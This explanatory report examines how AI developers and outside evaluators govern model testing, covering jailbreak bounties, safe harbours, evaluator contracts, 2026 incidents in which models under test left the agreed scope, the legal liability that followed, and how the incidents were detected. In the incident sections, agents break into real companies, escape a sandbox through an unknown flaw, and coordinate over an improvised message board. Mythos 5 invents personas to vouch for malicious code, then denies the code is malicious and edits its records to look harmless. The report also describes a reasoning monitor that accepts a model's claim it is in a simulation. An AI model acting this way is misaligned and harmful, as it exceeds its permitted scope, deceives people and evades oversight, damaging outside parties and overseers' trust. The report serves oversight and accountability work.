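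*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, calls for standard forms for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would address a weakness of ordinary bounties. A jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who reports it to one developer may have no permission to test the other models or warn their developers. Anthropic's policy helps because the company encourages separate reports to each affected developer and promises not to restrict them.

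In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne turned much of this into standard wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if others sue them (HackerOne, 2026). The *Safe Harbor* also says companies should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice, and the company should not withdraw protection retroactively.

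HackerOne applies its older safe harbour to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and in May its bounty page did not show that it had adopted the AI version. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment on the AI version's launch, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Adopting it would not change a programme's scope, so a company could display the badge and still exclude the model that researchers most want to test.

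### Why companies are cautious

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty for mostly practical reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its impact is hard to measure. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Finally, a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, as Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains. OpenAI's July 2024 terms gave the related reason that safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

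These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify suing or banning the person who reports one. A company could promise to do neither without having to rank the jailbreaks or count duplicates.

The stronger reason to keep bans available is that a company can't see a user's motive. If it promised never to ban people who said they were doing research, criminals would say so too. Longpre and colleagues try to meet this objection by basing protection on what users do instead of what they claim. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, where a court can examine what happened, but less well for account bans, because a company may have to act within minutes and even the most careful appeal comes afterwards.

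In their bounties for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI give known people defined questions, so the testers' prompts are easier to distinguish from an attacker's. Anthropic says it has also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, one of its public models. As a compromise, companies could issue similar research accounts for less dangerous topics, such as bias or bad medical advice, where there is much less reason for secrecy.

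### What commissioned evaluators agree to

A commissioned evaluator can get permission for work that would get an ordinary user banned. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), for example, the company may let vetted safety auditors receive answers that its models refuse to give others. In return, the evaluator accepts limits on what it can test and publish. The full contracts are mostly private, but evaluators and developers have disclosed some of their terms.

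The developer and the evaluator agree on the scope of the work, but the developer has more bargaining power because it controls access. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI let a team from the evaluation organisation METR investigate on its premises for six days. The team read about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour "arose during training".

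That exclusion mattered because OpenAI's own account of the break-in described a training run in which complicated cheating became more common and training then reinforced it. OpenAI disclosed this, so it can't have set the scope to hide the whole subject. But METR could not check the explanation, and the public had to rely on OpenAI for it. Michael Chen, a science adviser to California's emergency services office, called for a "third-party deep dive" into the findings.

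Apollo Research wants future agreements to cover training. It argues that a model may develop a tendency to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing obedient) and then stop showing visible signs of it before the final version. Under its proposal, the evaluator would first test versions saved during training, then inspect the training data, and finally review what the developer did when it noticed warning signs. Each of these three levels of access would expose more of the developer's trade secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with machines that the developer controls, so that a company could try this at little risk.

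**Unexpected findings.** A narrow scope causes the most trouble when a test turns up something unexpected. Under Larkfield's invented letter, Pell Assessments could follow up a strange answer from L-4 with more prompts, but it could not retrain L-4 to find out where the answer came from. Evaluators could ask for a clause that names someone at the developer who can widen the scope within a day. If the developer refuses to widen it and the evaluator may not publish that refusal, readers may assume that the evaluator looked into the problem and found nothing.

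Short deadlines make it harder for testers to negotiate when something unexpected comes up. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm, which runs hacking tests for several AI developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours to return results from thousands of simulations or more.

**Payment.** METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from several of them, MINT Research reports. Free credits are worth money, but an evaluator can't spend them on salaries, so losing them would be more likely to disrupt its tests than to shut it down.

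Other evaluators are businesses that developers hire, and Irregular calls developers its customers. A paid firm can still be honest, as accountants often are, but it has a reason to avoid annoying a client it hopes to keep. Brundage has suggested that developers could contribute to a common fund or "pay but not select" their auditors. The second idea addresses the conflict more directly, because an auditor gains little by pleasing a client who can't choose it again. Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they still need developers' cooperation.

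**Confidentiality and review.** Evaluators who have seen private information usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer may ask to read the report before publication. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, which it said was not true of the other reports on its website. A check for trade secrets is reasonable, but approval by communications staff is harder to justify because protecting the company's image is part of their job. METR was right to disclose this so that readers could take it into account.

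Confidentiality can also delay an evaluator's account of its own mistakes. After models escaped the intended limits of its tests in 2026, Irregular waited to publish its findings until all the customers concerned had commented. That was considerate to the customers, but it meant the public heard first from companies whose models were involved.

Secrecy can also protect a test from the developer. In an August 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a locked computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. A developer that never sees the questions can't train its next model to answer them. But Google's own services helped to verify the environment, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and neither published a safety score.

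Developers can loosen such terms when they prove too strict. Anthropic originally required partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shared Mythos, to keep their findings within the programme. In May 2026 it began allowing partners to share flaws, tools and advice with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they did so responsibly, according to Quartz (2026). The partners were using Mythos to examine other software, not evaluating Mythos itself, so the change doesn't show that an evaluator could publish criticism of the model.

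### Common standards for evaluators

Evaluators can resist bad terms more easily if they all make the same demands. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. A small firm that insists on such conditions on its own might lose the work to a less demanding rival, but a developer would find it more awkward to reject a standard that most respected evaluators share.

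The European Union's code for general-purpose AI gives evaluators firmer support. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff before releasing a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. After release, they agree to give selected outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission.

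The code comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these outside evaluators for testing or publishing their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

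A limit of thirty business days is a much better guarantee than Anthropic's open-ended wait for written confirmation. But it covers only evaluators the company selects under its published criteria. A researcher who applies and is turned down can rely only on the public policies described above. The code also allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would significantly increase the danger, and the developer will usually be the first to judge whether a case qualifies.

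American law is moving towards compulsory audits. A law that Illinois passed in July 2026 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire independent auditors from 2028 and publish summaries of the auditors' reports. The auditors will check compliance with the law, so the audits won't necessarily give anyone a right to test a model.

### The changes promised in August 2026

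On 4 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests by Irregular and by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI (2026) said it would review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, including how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on scope, and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation from other systems, passwords and other credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how to report incidents.

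NIST's 2008 manual on security testing covers most of these subjects, but agents make the details harder to get right. The British institute had named the networks its agents could attack and several systems they could not. It had also given them internet access to download tools, but had not explained which uses were allowed. The institute identified that omission as a possible cause.

The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but it did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. It may have needed the time to work out what had happened, but a developer would want to hear at once that its model had done something unexpected, because the same model might be running in other tests that week.

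Larkfield's letter already has a rule for stopping and a person to call. To cover the other subjects on OpenAI's list, Larkfield might add these terms:

> Before each test, Pell will check whether L-4 can reach the internet and will send us the result. If a test needs internet access, Ingrid Vale must approve it in writing, with a list of the sites L-4 may use and what it may do there. Pell will give L-4 only passwords made for the exercise. If L-4 obtains any other password, Pell will end the test and will not use that password. A member of Pell's staff will watch every test that has internet access and will be able to stop it. If L-4 acts outside the test environment, Pell will call us within two hours, even if it does not yet know the cause. Pell will also warn anyone affected, and does not need our permission.

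Terms like these would make testing slower and more expensive. Banning internet access would be simpler, but Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need it because real attackers use the internet. Monitoring is also difficult. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and its logs were already full of the hacking that the models were supposed to do. People couldn't watch every simulation, so it makes sense to reserve close supervision for the tests with internet access.

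Irregular plans to work with customers on a clearer way to document each test's set-up and assumptions, and to check repeatedly that the invented company names in its exercises don't belong to real organizations. It wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident. It also promised an open white paper on safe testing practices, to which OpenAI said it would contribute.

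These commitments are sensible, but they are still only promises to write better terms. OpenAI did not promise to publish the results of its review, and neither company gave a date for new contract wording. A published model agreement would be more useful than a general statement of best practice, because smaller evaluators could adopt it and outsiders could see what a developer had agreed to.

### Contract workers with no agreement of their own

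A person who tests models through a staffing or data vendor fits neither system well. The worker has an account that the public doesn't have, so they are not an ordinary uninvited researcher. But the worker's agreement is with the vendor, and usually the developer's is too. The worker may never have seen the scope the developer set, and may not know who at the developer could explain it.

The contractor in the Mythos case appears to have been in roughly this position. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover systems that a contractor or service provider runs, even under an Anthropic web address. Researchers are supposed to follow that company's policy instead. Anthropic's policy also excludes "compromises involving an insider" but does not define an insider. A contract worker who wanted to report an open route to Mythos through a vendor's system could therefore have been unsure whether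 the safe harbour applied, even after reading the policy carefully.

HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research is similarly limited to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A developer might own the model while the vendor controls the accounts used to access it. The worker's confidentiality agreement with the vendor could add to the confusion by forbidding direct contact with the developer. The worker could instead report the fault to a supervisor at the vendor, but the supervisor may have caused it, and a temporary worker can lose the next assignment without being given a reason.

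Developers could fix much of this by requiring vendors, in their contracts, to give each worker a short list of permitted models, close the worker's account when the assignment ends, and pass on the developer's contact for urgent reports. The notice to workers might read: "If your account opens a model that is not on this list, do not send it a prompt. Call Larkfield. Neither Larkfield nor your employer will penalise you for reporting it." This notice would probably not have deterred someone who wanted to share Mythos with friends, but a more conscientious worker would have known what to do.

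## Who answers when the AI being tested leaves the agreed scope?

In several tests in 2026, the model went beyond the agreed scope while the people running the test thought they were staying within it. Nobody can sue or prosecute a model, so any legal responsibility falls on the evaluator that ran the test, the developer that supplied the model, or both. No court has yet decided how to divide it.

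### Irregular's tests

The evaluation firm Irregular gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, although the environment did have internet access.

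Anthropic's prompt put no limit on where Claude could look for the hidden text. That would have been harmless if the statement about the internet had been true, because there would have been nowhere else to look. But it was false, so Claude had instructions to attack that didn't rule out real companies. Irregular adds that the instructions in one scenario gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. But giving an address doesn't rule out other targets, so a model that failed to get in there could still look elsewhere.

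In that scenario, Irregular had invented a company name that turned out to match a real, little-known website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. OpenAI says one of its models also broke into a real site that shared the fictional target's name. In other scenarios, Claude Mythos 5, a later model than the Mythos Preview of the April case, put harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased Claude model broke into another company's application. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

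The explanations of the open connection don't quite match. Anthropic calls it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said the environment had internet access for realism, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A misconfiguration would be mainly the fault of whoever set up the machines, but if the companies had different assumptions about internet access, both should have checked.

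Irregular traces the problem to one scenario, while Anthropic counted three. Choosing an unlucky company name is a small mistake, but an open connection that contributed to the problem in several scenarios suggests a more general fault in how the companies prepared their tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It left internet access open on purpose and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

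Mythos 5 went beyond scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of theirs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave independently, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

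In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and one invented account publicly thanked another for its "independent verification" (diagram reproduced in Willison, 2026). A human maintainer refused the code. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise, which iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes to coincidental matches in names and keywords. AISI found no resulting harm.

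The prompt listed permitted and forbidden systems but did not mention the rest of the internet, which AISI had opened so that agents could download tools. It also did not forbid the agents to deceive people. AISI says that such a rule had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. A human penetration tester would hardly need to be told not to deceive people unconnected to the client.

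In several runs, the lists also wrongly marked the intended way into the practice network as out of scope, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. An agent with that prompt could not finish the task without breaking a rule. AISI accepts that this may have encouraged the behaviour, but it also found runs in which an agent with correct instructions still went after real people. Better wording would probably have prevented some, but not all, of the 19 actions.

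### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI ran the test that led to July's break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without an outside evaluator. It was measuring its own models' hacking ability, with some safety filters off, in an environment closed to the internet except for a utility that installed software. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that utility and used it to get out. OpenAI's first assessment was that they then broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it held the test's solutions.

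KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described the break-in as a matter of scope. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The models in the AISI and Irregular tests had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models got out through a hole that nobody knew about. That makes OpenAI harder to blame, although it had chosen to rely on a single piece of software to contain models that were skilled at hacking.

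### Who had control?

The evaluator usually bears the most responsibility, because it builds the environment and can close it off. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applied this reasoning to AISI in *Control, ownership, perspective*. He argued that AISI was responsible because it was AISI's operation, even though the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Martin is right about most of what went wrong, since AISI wrote the prompt and opened the connection. But the developers had let AISI turn off their filters. A developer that lowers a model's safeguards removes a protection for everyone the model might reach, so it should at least ask whether the model will be online. Anthropic had a larger part in the Irregular incidents because its own prompt contained the false statement. Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching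 the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for engineers, but not an admission of legal liability.

Blaming the model can distract from all this. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Kate Klonick observed that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did not describe negligence or a badly configured environment. A developer looks better if an incident is attributed to how capable its models are than to inadequate precautions.

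### Negligence

Negligence is the most likely basis for a private lawsuit, according to legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The victim would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused foreseeable damage. The experts added that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

OpenAI had some warning before July. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to a May paper about the benchmark OpenAI was using. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that study, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different weakness from the assigned one. Using the wrong weakness in a practice system is much less serious than attacking an outside party. Still, OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, so the company had reason to expect its models to go beyond the target it gave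 them.

AISI had a more direct warning, because it began its test four days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in and two days after Anthropic stopped all its own cyber evaluations. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also says that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it is hard to argue that they were impractical.

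A claim against AISI would be weakest on damage, since AISI found no real harm. The company whose data Opus 4.7 reached has a better case, but courts in Britain and America often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation. Irregular has pointed out that the real website lacked several common protections. A court might reduce the damages for that reason, though weak security does not give anyone permission to access a site.

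Under other legal theories, the victim would not have to prove carelessness. An employer can be liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, whether or not the employer knew of them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is untested whether courts would extend this rule to an AI agent.

English law also has an old rule, from a case about a reservoir that flooded a mine, for people who keep something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that courts might adapt it to AI agents. However, judges have mostly confined the rule to damage to neighbouring land. It also fits AISI's case badly, because AISI let its agents use the internet and they did not escape from anything.

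### Contract

An engagement letter binds the developer and the evaluator, but usually not the people a model attacks, because they haven't signed it. Suppose that during a test by Pell Assessments, Larkfield's model L-4 breaks into the website of a real bakery that has the same name as a company invented for the test. The bakery could sue Pell, Larkfield or both for negligence, and neither could defend itself by saying that the letter made the other responsible.

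The letter would matter when Larkfield and Pell argued over the bill. The extra terms Larkfield might add require Pell to check whether L-4 can reach the internet and to report the result. If Pell skipped that check and Larkfield had to pay the bakery, Larkfield would have a good claim to recover the money. Its claim would be much weaker without those terms, if each side had assumed something different about the connection. A promise to repay is also worth little if the evaluator is a small firm without the money or insurance to honour it.

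A model can also break a contract with a third party by opening an account. GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the AISI activity took place, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. A court would have to decide whether an agent that accepts a website's terms binds the organisation running it. AISI avoided the question by working with GitHub to clean up.

### Crimes that need a guilty mind

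Anyone who deliberately did what these models did would probably have committed a crime, but it is hard to identify a person who had the necessary state of mind. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person who gains unauthorised access commits an offence only if they know it is unauthorised. Irregular's staff did not know their models were online, and AISI's staff meant the agents to attack only the practice networks.

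The Act also makes it an offence to impair a computer recklessly, and it treats "causing an act to be done" as doing it, which could cover someone who sets an agent to work. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the person must still know the act is unauthorised, because the recklessness concerns only the harm. The offence therefore does not seem to apply to someone who did not know that the agent would touch an outsider's computer.

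American law has a similar obstacle. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a plausible case against a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. They rely on a section of the federal hacking law that covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". The same section requires that the person "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so recklessness about damage is not enough if the access was an accident. A victim suing under that law must also show that someone violated it.

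Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. The case shows that a person can be guilty of what a program does without further instructions. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the damage, whereas an evaluator intends its agent to stay out of them.

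In June 2026 the President ordered the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That conclusion seems overstated, because an order about priorities does not remove the need to prove intent.

A prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who saw a model attacking a real company and let it continue, or who repeated a test after learning that it reached third parties. For cases without such knowledge, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offence would fit these incidents better than current law does. The law would need to state clearly which precautions are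 enough, or cautious evaluators might stop testing hacking ability.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The suit does not depend on proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack a computer.

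California alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the outsiders affected, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. If California can prove those earlier cases and show that OpenAI knew of them in time, it will be hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face.

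Bonta separately claims that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strong safeguards while removing them from the models it was testing. OpenAI could answer that lowered safeguards are normal in a capability test and that it had disclosed the practice. The state would then have to show that the public reasonably understood the promises to cover testing as well as products.

OpenAI has publicly responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies. But the argument is risky in court, because if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI could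 have foreseen it.

California wants fines of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for a far higher count, for example by including each user who saw a misleading promise. It also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change them. That order could matter most, because it might set the first binding conditions on how an American developer tests dangerous abilities.

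Even if California won completely, much of the question about outside evaluators would remain open. OpenAI built the environment, wrote the task and supplied the models, so the court does not need to divide blame between a developer and a separate tester. It would also be harder to accuse an evaluator of deceiving the public if it had made the public no promises.

### Does realism justify the risk?

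Evaluators say an unrealistic test gives false reassurance, since a model that fails in an isolated environment might succeed outside it. Irregular argues that removing the outside connection can defeat a test's purpose of finding out what criminals could do with the model after release. The people at risk from a bad test would also be at risk from a dangerous model that nobody had tested properly.

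Critics reply that the strangers never agreed to take part. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) similarly objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The last safeguard in the AISI case was a volunteer who maintains free software, and such volunteers get no say in the test and no share of the benefit from a developer's product launch.

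The critics have the stronger argument about the 2026 incidents, because the tests could have been realistic without them. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, and it could have allowed that without letting them open accounts and write to strangers. In Irregular's tests, the prompts described a sealed environment. If the environment was meant to be sealed, nobody chose the risk for the sake of realism, and if the outside connection was deliberate, the prompts misinformed the models about it.

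Some tests may need a live internet connection, such as a test of whether an agent can gather public information about a target. An evaluator can't get consent from everyone online, but it could let the agent read pages without sending anything, and recruit volunteers for the parts that involve deceiving people. It could also promise to compensate outsiders for any damage without requiring them to prove fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The incentive is weaker for a government institute, which pays with public money, and a large bill could drive small evaluation firms out of business. The developer can usually pay more easily, so it makes sense for the developer to guarantee the compensation.

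### When the model meets unintended access

A model that reaches a real system faces the same choice as a human tester, who should stop and tell the owner. The published records contain one clear case of a model stopping by itself and none of a model reporting what it had found. The table shows what happened when there were signs that a target was real.

| Model and test | Sign that the target was real | What the model did |
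|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Irregular | Its written reasoning recognised a real company in all four runs | Continued, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5, Irregular | It noted that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet | Concluded that it was in a simulation and published |
| Unreleased Claude model, Irregular | The target's account had no connection with the exercise | Stopped |
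| Mythos 5, AISI | Someone publicly warned that its code was malicious | Denied it and edited earlier activity to look harmless |

The unreleased Claude model did better than the others, but it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application. Anthropic learned of the case later by reading transcripts, and does not describe the model alerting anyone. A human contractor who left at that point without telling anyone would have met the duty to stop but not the duty to report.

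The false prompt partly excuses the Claude models in Irregular's tests. A person whose employer said that every reachable system was fake would also have a decent defence, at least until there was clear evidence otherwise. Anthropic concedes that a human in Mythos 5's position would probably have realised that the systems were real, since the model had gone as far as trying to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account. The excuse is weaker in the AISI test, where internet access was part of the set-up, although AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects the question of what the agent understood, and when, to affect how investigators judge supervision and foreseeability, but not to settle whether any person had criminal intent.

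Anthropic notes that only the most recent of its three models stopped, which would fit with newer models behaving better, but it cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI's results are a further reason for caution, because Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions there even though it is newer than Opus 4.7.

These records probably also leave out much good behaviour. Anthropic searched for signs that Claude could reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed off, but it reported only the incidents in which Claude then broke into something. A model that noticed the open connection and left it alone would not appear among them. AISI found no unsanctioned action by the agents in 112 of its 122 runs. Some of those agents may have considered attacking a real system and decided against it, while others may never have thought of it.

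Evaluators could make it easier for a model to stop and alert someone when it may have left the agreed scope. Pell's tester has Ingrid Vale's phone number, and L-4 could have, for example, a command that pauses the run and alerts a person. Its prompt might include the instruction "If a system may belong to anyone outside this exercise, stop using it and send an alert." Pell could then test the rule by placing a harmless decoy that looks like an outsider's system within reach and counting how often L-4 sent the alert. A good score would not justify leaving L-4's internet access open, since AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

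## How do AI companies find and handle such cases?

In 2026, AI companies and evaluators were often slow to discover that a person or a model had gone beyond the agreed scope. Some noticed within days, but Anthropic took about seven months to find one incident. Once they knew, they generally told the people affected fairly quickly, though several gave the public incomplete accounts.

The table covers the contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview and the main cases in which a model under test attacked outsiders.

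| Case | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | Whom they told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos Preview | From 7 April | A reporter, by 21 April | Not known | 21 April |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July | 30 July |
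| Claude in Irregular's tests, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August or later | The victims, before publication | After 31 August |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Before 29 July | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |

### Detection

A reporter revealed the Mythos access. Anthropic may have had warnings of its own, but it has not mentioned any. The group gave the model dull tasks, so a monitor looking for hacking would have found little. Checking which accounts were using Mythos would have been more useful, because an account not assigned to the model should have stood out.

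Anthropic also did not notice its evaluation incidents until outside news prompted a search. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own records. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the runs quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate. It contained a fourth incident, from January. An outside review can therefore help before it begins, because the company has to put its records in order.

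Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is reassuring but not conclusive, partly because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but it would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because it treated as true the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Claude may have the same weakness when it reviews other Claude transcripts, although it did flag the Mythos 5 incident in the large search.

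OpenAI's monitoring worked, but it raised an alert late and for a problem other than the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the platform as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which OpenAI's agents had also attacked. Staff investigating this activity found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, the two companies shared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

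AISI detected its case sooner. It says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on the last day of a four-day test. Monitoring data transfers doesn't require interpreting a model's reasoning. It would have been especially useful in Irregular's tests, where Anthropic expected no internet traffic, so a single outside connection would have revealed the fault.

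### Escalation

OpenAI staff saw signs of the problem at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared service OpenAI provided for downloading software. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scans to a hacking test and worked out that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. OpenAI says on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

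The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the 5 July response. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the company had the information and failed to pass it on to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

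OpenAI's explanation, which is plausible, is that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The security team dealt competently with a software flaw, but someone also needed to ask why models that were supposed to work alone were cooperating to exploit it, and a specialist in model behaviour would have been more likely to do so.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as most severe, though a network scan might not have qualified.

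Much less is known about escalation in the other cases. No public source shows whether anyone at the Mythos contractor's company noticed the extra use. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before its July review.

### Cutting off access

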